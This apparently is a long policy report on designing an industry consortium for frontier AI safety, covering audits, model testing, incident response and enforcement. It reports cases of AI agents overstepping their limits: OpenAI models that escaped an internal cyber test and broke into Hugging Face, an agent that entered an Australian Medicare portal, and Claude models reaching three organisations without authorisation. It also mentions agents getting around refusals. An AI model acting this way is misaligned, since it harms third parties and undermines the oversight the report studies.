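Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors wrongly passed a plant in 29 per cent of reports. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out in full, so many auditors probably skipped some tests.

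The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more accurate at the plants that had not chosen them. This is good evidence that the incentives, rather than the quality of the auditors, caused the improvement. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the cuts coming from the dirtiest plants.

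The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so a designer can't tell from it which change mattered most. The results also depended on a regulator that could act on them, though having one was not enough. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10 per cent of the plants. In a parallel trial, Duflo and colleagues raised government inspections at some plants from about two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution, perhaps because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

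3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* records that Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment and fixed fees. An AI consortium could easily copy the central pool, but random assignment needs several competent evaluators with no ties to the firm, and the field has few. Accuracy would also be harder to reward, because two teams can repeat a smoke measurement more easily than they can agree on how dangerous a model is.

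### Five ways to test a frontier model

AI developers and governments have tried or proposed five arrangements for testing. The table shows who would normally make the six decisions under each arrangement, unless a contract or law changed that. "Open" means the proposal's public outline doesn't settle the matter.

| | Company-chosen auditor | Embedded evaluator | Rival developer | Central review | Government testing |
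|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The company | Those in the contract | The two firms | All above a benchmark threshold | Those the company submits |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The company | The company | The two firms | The central body | The government |
| What access? | What the company allows | Continuous, within the contract | What the tested firm allows | Open | What the two sides agree |
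| Who sees the result? | The company | The company and the evaluator | Both firms | The central body and the company | The agency and the company |
| Who may publish? | The company | Depends on the contract | Both firms, by agreement | Open | Depends on the agreement |
| Who can delay? | The company | The company | The tested firm | The company at first, later the central body | The company, unless the government uses another power |

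An auditor chosen by the company it audits has the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old system. The White House Accord relies on company-chosen auditors, though it adds a board committee to read the results. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warned in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that even outside evaluators can face undue pressure when the company hires them. A developer's reputation may do more to keep its auditor honest than a textile plant's did, but only if outsiders learn about the failures.

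An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, as Amodei proposed in September. The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom, who were similarly placed, saw what visiting inspectors had missed, but they could change nothing until they went outside the company. An AI evaluator's contract should therefore name an outside body the evaluator may report to, and bar the company from ending the contract because of what the evaluator reports.

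Developers have begun to adopt this arrangement. An Anthropic employee initiated an embedded exercise that tested the company's monitoring of its own AI agents, and METR drew on that exercise. In October OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts, while Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. As of December 2026, neither company was publicly known to have given outside assessors power over a release.

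The same month, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were hindering safety work. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator needs to know which facts a confidentiality rule covers before finding a problem.

Developers have also tested one another's models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI did so with some safeguards relaxed, and they published their findings that August. The tests were a useful check on each firm's blind spots and showed that rivals can cooperate on testing. But the models were already on the market, so neither firm had to let a competitor delay a launch. A consortium could make better use of rivals' expertise with mixed teams like INPO's, by borrowing a few engineers from member firms, putting the secretariat in charge, and keeping the details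 of each model from the engineers' employers.

Hassabis proposed a standards body that would review models centrally. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he wants most of the body's directors to be independent. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so while the scheme was voluntary, a firm could still leave the staff too little time to test a model. By December no such body was operating.

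CAISI, which tests models for the US government, can't forbid a release, but other parts of the government have found ways to stop one. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted. OpenAI released the model publicly after more negotiation and testing by the Commerce Department. The government thus has the strongest power to delay a release, but in this case no firm could have known beforehand what would trigger a delay or how to end it.

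### A failed test ten days before launch

Ten days before launch, the launching firm's model breaks into a test network in two of ten attempts. One break-in is enough to fail the test. The firm believes the test network was unrealistically weak, and it has already told customers the launch date.

If a firm chooses its own auditor, the result goes to the firm and perhaps to a committee of its board. The firm can dispute the test or hire another auditor. Suppose a model passes a test if it fails to break into a system in ten attempts. A model that breaks in on 20 per cent of its attempts has an 11 per cent chance of passing. If three auditors test the same model, the chance that at least one reports a pass rises to 29 per cent. If the firm may publish only the pass, its rivals won't learn of the failures. Requiring every auditor to register a test before starting it would prevent this.

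An embedded evaluator would probably have noticed the problem weeks earlier, when it was easier to fix. The firm can't easily seek a more lenient opinion, because the evaluator already knows about the failure. If the managers go ahead anyway, the evaluator can go to the board. After that, the evaluator's options depend on the contract. Without a right to report outside the firm, the evaluator must either keep quiet or break the agreement, with the launch a few days away.

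If a rival ran the test, the firm will suspect it of choosing a weak network on purpose, especially if the rival has its own launch coming up. The two firms could easily spend the ten days arguing about the network, and the firm's launch would then go ahead on schedule. A neutral referee could repeat the test within a few days, but would need access to the model, which the firm may again refuse.

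Under central review, the model arrived 30 days before launch and the staff took 20 days to test it. While the scheme is voluntary, the firm can release the model even if it fails. Once passing is compulsory, a firm whose model fails has ten days to fix the fault and pass a retest. The founders need to decide whether a failure restarts the 30 days. If it does, the firm must wait another month after even a small repair, and it will dispute every result. If the staff repeat only the failed test, the firm may still launch on time, but a hurried repair could cause a new fault that the repeated test doesn't cover.

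If CAISI ran the test, its staff tell the firm the results, and probably tell other officials too. The firm can still launch unless the government steps in. The most likely outcome may be a bargain like OpenAI's, in which a small group of approved customers gets the model first. That reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but it also lets officials choose which businesses get early access.

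A consortium could write a similar bargain into its rules. A failed test would delay the general release for fourteen days, or longer if the independent directors extended the delay, but the firm could still release the model to approved testers. Meanwhile, the firm could repair the model, get a second evaluator chosen by lot, or appeal to the independent directors. This would limit the damage from a mistaken test and stop the launching firm from winning simply by waiting ten days. But the model would still be running inside the firm, and METR's findings on rogue deployments concern that kind of use. The rules would therefore also have to specify which internal uses must stop after a failure, which none of the five arrangements clearly requires.

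## Who acts when an incident occurs

Suppose the launching firm in the seven-firm case is now selling its model, and an agent built on it breaks into a hospital's computers. The firm wants a few weeks to investigate before anyone else hears of it. But the hospital can't protect its patients' records until it knows about the break-in, and the other six firms may be running agents that could do the same thing.

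Asking members for permission to send a warning is slow even when nobody objects. Suppose each of the seven firms' representatives has a 70 per cent chance of answering a call within two hours, independently of the others, and always agrees once reached. If all seven must consent, the warning goes out within two hours only 8 per cent of the time. If four are enough, it goes out within two hours 87 per cent of the time. A duty officer who needs nobody's consent can send the warning as soon as she has written it.

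### From detection to closure

| Link in the chain | Can it wait for members' consent? | What the secretariat needs to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No | Power to make every member search its records by a set date |
| Report to the consortium | No | A written trigger and a deadline in hours |
| Classification | No, for a first rating | Written criteria, with a right for members to change the rating later |
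| Warning to other members | No | Permission to pass on technical details without naming the firm |
| Notice to victims and governments | No | A deadline after which staff send the notice themselves, a list of contacts and legal protection |
| Investigation | A few days, to settle its scope | A right to records and interviews, and a duty on the firm to preserve evidence |
| Publication | Yes, while the flaw is still open to attack | A default date and a short list of permitted redactions |
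| Closure | Yes | Written conditions, and a debrief that members review |

The trigger for a report should be an event, such as an agent entering a system without permission, regardless of how serious it was. Engineers can often establish fairly quickly whether an agent got in, but if the trigger depended on seriousness, a firm with a reputation to protect could debate that for weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if they must include a finished analysis of causes by a short deadline. A consortium can avoid this by asking for two reports. The first, due within 72 hours, would state only which system the agent entered, when, and whether the access has stopped. The second could follow a month later and explain the causes.

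The staff also need protection from the firms they write about. In the membership contract, each firm can agree that the secretariat may tell a victim a fixed list of facts, and can promise not to sue over a warning sent in good faith. Members can't undo a mistaken warning by reviewing it later, but they can narrow the conditions for sending warnings or dismiss a director who keeps raising false alarms. The secretariat can warn other members on weak evidence, because a false warning mostly wastes some engineers' time. Naming a firm in public should require stronger evidence.

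### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum already has a channel for warnings between developers. All its member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as methods of getting past their safeguards
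- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or cyber attacks

Sharing is voluntary, and only member firms may receive the information. They may use it for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's staff handle at least some of the material. The Forum's *Privacy Notice* describes collecting shared information from the firms and says this information occasionally includes users' prompts and models' answers. The exchange is confidential, and the Forum has built legal protections for intellectual property and against antitrust claims. Its public descriptions do not specify whether a firm can warn only some members.

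Evidence that members use the agreement comes mainly from the Forum itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of methods for defeating safeguards. It also reported that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cyber security requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it has not published the number of warnings or described a flaw that was fixed because of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, found the details of implementation and use unclear.

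A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese developers who trained models on the outputs of American models. If the account is right, this channel for sharing information works when members face a common outside opponent. But copying threatens the firms' own business, so the case is little evidence of whether a firm would use the channel to report something embarrassing.

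The agreement also handles some incidents poorly. It has an obvious category for attacks on a firm's model, but no equally obvious one for attacks by the model on somebody else. The firm could share what it learned from such an attack as a dangerous capability, but the agreement is voluntary and doesn't oblige it to. Even if the firm did, a victim outside the Forum would not receive the warning.

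The Forum keeps information sharing separate from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to a government, and from incident response, which the affected developer mainly leads. It argues that firms will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. Its members would benefit from this separation, but others share the concern. Timothy Laseter, a professor of operations strategy quoted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), thinks the worst outcome would be for companies to hide flaws because they feared punishment or a shutdown. A consortium can meet this concern by having members promise not to use a firm's report against it, while still requiring the firm to tell the victim.

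The Frontier Model Forum would need more staff to run an emergency desk. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue for the latest year as $3 million, and staffing one desk day and night takes about five people. The report also lists the six board members, most of whom work in policy or public affairs at their companies. In an emergency, they would probably have to consult their companies' engineers and lawyers before voting.

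### The counter-terrorism forum

Internet companies have more experience handling shared emergencies, through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which works against terrorist use of online platforms. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and copies of the video spread faster than companies could remove them. GIFCT's members responded by creating the Content Incident Protocol.

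GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* set four conditions for activation: there was a real attack, the attacker or an accomplice had filmed it, the video showed murder or attempted murder, and the video was spreading on members' platforms or was certain to reach them. No single person or organisation could activate the protocol. When the operating board declared an incident, members pooled hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a copy of the video without receiving the video itself.

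GIFCT's board consists of employees of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two companies that the members elect each year. According to GIFCT, Discord and Twitch hold the elected seats in 2026. An Independent Advisory Committee brings together civil society groups, governments and international bodies, and its chair always comes from outside government. In GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), the chair acknowledged that the board and staff may ignore the committee's advice as long as they explain why.

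The staff have acted before the board decided whether to activate the protocol. By June 2022, GIFCT and its members had started communicating about more than 270 attacks, but the board had activated the protocol for only three. The third was a racist shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on a Saturday in May 2022. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), a public debrief, records that staff and members were already exchanging information when the protocol took effect at 4.52 p.m.

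The shooting had started at about 2.30 p.m., so activation took more than two hours. Confirming that a video existed and was spreading probably took some of that time, but the debrief doesn't separate this from the time the board needed to decide. The useful part of the arrangement for an AI consortium is that staff could talk to members in the meantime.

GIFCT closed the Buffalo activation after about 26 hours, when members reported on how often people were still trying to upload the material. By then members had added about 870 visually distinct images and videos to the shared database, and they could continue adding more. GIFCT published its debrief 40 days after the attack, acknowledging that planned tools for recognising links and the PDF files of attackers' manifestos had not been ready. An AI consortium could likewise end its emergency meetings while keeping the technical defences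 running, and set a date for the debrief before anyone knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

In 2025 GIFCT replaced the protocol with three types of activation, described in GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*. The type for attackers' own videos still needs a board decision. Another, the Incident Advisory, is deliberately flexible and suits events where little is clear. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 27 activations of all kinds from March 2019 to August 2025, and 29 more from then until early October 2026, 14 of them Incident Advisories. More attacks may explain some of the increase, but it also makes sense that members issue more alerts when they don't have to be sure of the facts.

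GIFCT alerted the advisers about Buffalo only after activation, so they had no part in the decision. Their absence matters little when every company wants the same video removed, but it would matter more if an AI consortium's operating board had to declare an incident that one of its own firms had caused. Governments have also kept their own procedures. The Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises* describes New Zealand's three-level crisis process, which connects to GIFCT's.

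### Why banks can limit their own warnings

Banks share warnings about cyber attacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). A member that submits information gives it a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol, a common system for marking how widely information may be shared. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* requires the source of a red item to name its audience. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the centre turns members' submissions into alerts, but red and amber items can't leave the membership. Version 1.0 of the standard, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, required the source's explicit permission to share an item more widely than its colour allowed.

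The centre's staff can still make a warning more useful. In *"Data Marking" syntaxes*, a 2015 discussion on a mailing list of the standards body OASIS, a participant explained that the centre often tried to remove the member's name from a warning so that it could share the warning with partners. If the member insisted that only the centre's members see it, the centre complied. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, and FS-ISAC does not count that forum's subscribers as members, so an amber warning from a bank should not reach a regulator automatically.

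Letting the source decide who sees its information is reasonable when the source is the victim. A bank may lose customers if an attack on it becomes public, and it would probably report less if it couldn't control who was told. In the hospital case, however, the firm with the information is responsible for the intrusion, and the same control would let it veto the notice to its own victim. An AI consortium could copy the bank rules for attacks on its members, but it needs a different rule when a member's model has harmed somebody else. Under that rule, the firm could keep its trade secrets out of the notice but would have no say in whether the victim received it.

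### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was the first to disclose the July 2026 intrusion into its systems. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had entered them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. After an internal investigation, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their cyber capabilities.

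A secretariat would have known about the breach on 16 July, because Hugging Face had made it public. It could then have asked every member whether the agent was theirs and required an answer within a day. This would have saved at most five days, and perhaps fewer, because OpenAI still had to trace the activity.

The secretariat could have done more good by requiring all members to search for similar cases. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations after learning of OpenAI's breach, and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do the same kind of review but couldn't require it. Its review took at most two weeks from the first public news, so a consortium could reasonably set a deadline of about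 two weeks.

When Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to a Chinese model that it could run itself. A secretariat could arrange in advance for members to give verified victims emergency access to suitable models. Its staff could grant access without a vote, provided members had already agreed who qualifies and what victims may do with the models.

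OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the incident together. On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a technical report, and METR published its own investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, credits the voluntary investigations with concrete lessons but criticises their limited scope, which left important questions open. Public authorities did not resolve those questions. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and although OpenAI notified the European Union, EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

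A consortium could have required an outside investigation by contract. It would still have had to choose the investigators independently of OpenAI and agree in advance on what they could see, while OpenAI had no reason to restrict it. A coalition of policy groups wanted the White House to open an inquiry with independent auditors. Public Citizen, which signed the coalition's letter, argued that the breach had ended "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". Anthropic's review shows that voluntary action can find real incidents, but the public learned of them only because Anthropic chose to look and then to publish.

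### The Medicare portal

OpenAI began a wider review of its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face breach. It found that in June an agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

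The access took place on 18 June, American time. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts government documents in chronological order, which shows what happened between those dates. The table uses Australian time.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Could a secretariat have shortened it? |
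|---|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | Only by requiring an earlier search |
| From internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | Yes, by almost all of it |
| From email to a person reading it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | Yes, by telephoning the right agency |
| From reading to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Perhaps slightly, with better evidence |
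| From then to telling the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | No, this was the government's job |

A secretariat with authority to notify would have made the most difference after 12 August. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days, and the secretariat to tell the government within one more, Australia would have known by 16 August, 25 days earlier than it did. This assumes OpenAI would have obeyed the rule. The secretariat would have had no other obvious way to learn of the access, because the agency that ran the portal didn't know about it.

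Authority to notify would not have helped in the first 54 days. OpenAI found the access by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, which a small central staff could not have done alone. An embedded evaluator might have seen the results as they came in, but someone still had to start the search. A standing rule could have required firms to check each internet-connected run within two weeks for signs that an agent had got around a refusal. That might have revealed the Medicare access in early July, before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, and given OpenAI a reason to look harder at its other tests. Such a rule would be expensive and would produce false alarms. Firms would also have to accept it before an incident, when they have the least reason to do so.

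The secretariat could also have delivered the message better. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email that day. Australia's digital intelligence agency heard about the breach on 15 September, and its AI Safety Institute on 19 September. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, later complained that OpenAI's report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC. A consortium can easily avoid sending reports to the wrong place by keeping a tested list of government contacts who answer at night.

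The case also shows why the duty to report should not depend on severity. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable". If OpenAI had only had to report serious incidents, it could have defended saying nothing, but a rule covering any unauthorised entry would have required it to report.

Victims may also want to control publication. On 18 September the head of cyber security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so secrecy protected it less, although staff were still checking what the agent had done. A consortium should let a victim delay publication while an attacker could still use the flaw. After that, it should publish on the default date unless the independent directors find a specific reason to wait.

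## Enforcing decisions on members that can leave

In the seven-firm case, suppose the launching firm's model has failed its test and the rules require the firm to delay the general release for fourteen days, but the firm releases the model the next morning. The consortium can respond in several ways, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | What it costs the firm | Who should impose it | When it fails |
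|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | An awkward conversation | Secretariat staff | The managers who read it chose to launch |
| Notice to the firm's board | Questions from directors who can replace the managers | The secretariat's director | The board approved the launch |
| Publication | Reputation, and perhaps customers | The secretariat's director, after the firm has had a few days to reply | Customers want the model more than they fear it |
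| Loss of a certificate | Sales to buyers that insist on it | Independent directors | Few buyers insist |
| Fine | Money | Independent directors | The firm earns more from the launch, or refuses to pay |
| Suspension | Votes and the use of the consortium's name | Independent directors | The firm can do without both |
| Expulsion | Everything that membership brings | Independent directors, with an appeal | The firm wanted to be free of the rules |

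The other member firms should stay out of these decisions because their business interests give them reasons to vote that have little to do with the model. Every rival gains if the launching firm loses customers, but a rival with its own risky launch next month has a reason to vote for leniency.

Members receive safety information as well as status, and a suspended firm that no longer hears about new attacks is more likely to have an accident. The consortium should therefore suspend the firm's votes but keep sending it warnings.

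Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an enforcer should start with persuasion and escalate only when a firm resists, while keeping a severe penalty in reserve. Firms cooperate early partly to avoid that penalty. If a consortium's most severe sanction is harmless, member firms will probably ignore its warnings.

### Why expulsion is weak in a voluntary body

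Suppose the fourteen-day delay would cost the launching firm $200 million, and membership is worth $50 million a year to the firm. Expulsion would cost more than the delay only if the firm expected to stay out for more than four years. A consortium that had just lost one of its seven members would probably readmit the firm sooner. But if the firm could not sell its model without being a member, expulsion would cost it all its revenue, so it would wait the fourteen days.

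Expelling a firm also hurts the consortium because, as in the earlier model of members leaving, the standard no longer covers that firm's products. The threat of expulsion is therefore hard to believe when the consortium has few members.

Founders can discourage members from leaving. Each firm could place a large deposit with a bank when it joins, from which the consortium could deduct fines. The bylaws could require a year's notice before a resignation takes effect and keep the firm bound by the rules until then. FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, can still discipline a firm for two years after it leaves. These arrangements deter a firm that would gain only modestly from breaking a rule, but a firm that thinks its future depends on one launch may be willing to forfeit its deposit.

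Outsiders can also make leaving less attractive. The nuclear operators' institute had the support of an insurer that wanted to see its evaluations, and chief executives put pressure on one another. An AI consortium without a similar ally has to rely on what its members would lose by leaving.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental code, is the best-known case of an industry code without strong enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers launched the code the next year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. In the early years the American companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside audits.

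*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other American chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and after joining they reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did.

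This comparison counts against the claim that Responsible Care made members improve faster than their competitors. It doesn't show that the code slowed them down, because dirtier companies may have had more trouble improving for unrelated reasons. The comparison also suggests that a weak code attracts the companies that most need a better reputation, so membership of an AI consortium may be a poor sign of safety.

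In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used influences on a firm's decision to join, such as regulatory pressure, to separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that chose it. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

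The estimate assumes that these influences affected pollution only by leading companies to join, which nobody can fully test. If regulatory pressure also changed how a plant operated, the figure could be wrong. The study also doesn't explain the increase. Members may have expected the code to protect them from criticism and stricter laws, and so felt less need to spend money on cleaner plants.

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013). Using a similar method for the same years, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of more than two-thirds. The method has the same weakness, but if both estimates are roughly right, a code without penalties can work when breaking it hurts the company that breaks it. An explosion destroys the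 company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant.

The same split might appear in an AI consortium. Developers have their own reasons to prevent theft of their models, so good security advice could be enough. They have less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people, so standards for those safeguards are more likely to need penalties.

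The American association began to require outside certification in 2005. The data in all three studies end before that, so they can't show whether certification solved the problem. It may not have, because certifiers check a company's management system rather than set a limit on its emissions, and the company hires the certifier. When plants in Gujarat hired and paid their own auditors, the auditors passed many plants that broke the pollution limit.

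### FINRA, a regulator that brokers cannot leave

An American brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. FINRA can fine or suspend a firm, and expelling it normally ends its business as a broker. It can also bar individuals from the industry. This matters because a manager who breaks the rules could otherwise escape the firm's penalty by moving to another firm.

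The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA's rules generally need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A firm that FINRA has disciplined can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Public governors hold a majority on FINRA's board, with 12 seats to the industry's 10, and they can't have a material business relationship with an industry member.

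Critics accuse FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. For example, if compliance costs $10 million and a firm that breaks the rule has a one in four chance of paying a $20 million fine, breaking the rule costs it $5 million on average.

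FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. According to Kahn, the consultancy SLCG found that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in a stricter FINRA. But a count of zero is hard to dismiss, and it shows that compulsory membership doesn't make a regulator willing to act.

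### Alpine Securities and the limits of private expulsion

FINRA can close a company by expelling it, so American courts have begun to consider how far a private body may go before the government reviews its decision. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel decided to expel Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, over its treatment of customers' money. Alpine appealed. The next year FINRA accused Alpine of continuing to break the rules and began a fast-track proceeding that could have led to its expulsion before any SEC review.

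Alpine sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that immediate expulsion gave a private body too much government power. The ruling was preliminary rather than a final judgment on FINRA's structure, and it let FINRA's proceeding against Alpine continue. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

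If Congress made membership of an AI body a condition of releasing a model, the body would probably face the same limit. Expulsion would stop a firm from releasing models, but it would have to wait for the government, and a dangerous model might stay on sale in the meantime. A voluntary consortium can expel a member immediately because no law makes membership necessary, but the firm can keep selling its models. It would probably be best to let the private body investigate and impose lighter penalties, and to give a government official a separate emergency power to stop a model.

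### Which parts of FINRA the AI plans copy

Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, but the two arrangements that developers have since planned or signed leave out FINRA's main powers. Thomas wants Congress to copy nearly all of those powers.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Thomas's design | Standards Authority (planned) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes | Not at first | Yes | No | No |
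| Do independent directors have a majority? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No joint board |
| Does government supervise the rules? | Yes | Yes, details open | Yes | No | No |
| What can it do to a firm? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Eventually, keep a failed model off the US market | Order extra tests; government handles severe penalties | Undecided | Nothing |
| Can a firm appeal to government? | Yes | Not stated | Yes, then to a court | Not stated | Not applicable |

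Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary membership but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory scheme. Without a date or trigger for making membership compulsory, each member can argue that the tests are not ready yet. The founders could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a standard for readiness, such as two teams testing the same model and reaching the same result nine times out of ten.

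Thomas considers enforcement the least developed part of the proposals. In his design, the private body's staff would audit developers and try to settle disputes. The body would impose lighter sanctions itself, such as extra testing for a borderline model, while the government would impose large fines and suspend models already in use. The government could also sanction the private body, or punish a developer directly if the body did nothing. His plan does not depend on expulsion, so it would mostly avoid the question in the Alpine case.

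His way of choosing directors is stricter than you would guess from FINRA's numbers alone. A candidate for an independent seat would need the votes of a majority of the industry directors and a majority of the sitting independent directors, and the supervising agency could veto the winner. This should produce directors whom both sides respect, but it also gives the industry directors a collective veto over the people meant to restrain them, which they could use to keep out anyone known for being strict.

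The supervising agency may also have political reasons to be strict or lenient. Thomas argues that a president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board with long, staggered terms would be better protected from politics than the agency above it. But that protection can't stop the agency from refusing to approve the board's rules or from dropping a case on appeal.

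Congress could take years to pass such a law. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the executive branch could buy only from developers that meet the private body's standards, once CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has approved those standards. A developer that lost its certificate would then lose its federal contracts.

### Licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers for staying rather than requiring them to join. A government commission would license several private regulators. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer under tort law over harm that a user caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

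The reward of legal protection gives the private regulator something to take away. In the earlier example, membership was worth $50 million a year. Suppose the launching firm also sees a 1 per cent chance each year of a $5 billion judgment over misuse. Legal protection is then worth another $50 million a year, and the firm would accept the fourteen-day delay if it expected more than two years outside, instead of more than four. This strengthens enforcement, but it would have little effect on a firm that expects courts to reject such claims anyway.

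Under Ball's plan, developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model. A company whose model escaped from an internal test and attacked somebody, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, would still have to defend itself in court.

Competition between private regulators could make them cheaper and more inventive, but it also lets developers look for the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is that if the commission revokes a regulator's licence for negligence, every developer under that regulator loses its legal protection, even those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients.

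Ball calls revoking a regulator's licence a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. But frontier AI has few companies. If one regulator certified four of the seven, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might tolerate a lot of laxity before doing that. The commission would also need milder penalties, such as stopping a lenient regulator from taking new clients.

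### California's SB 813

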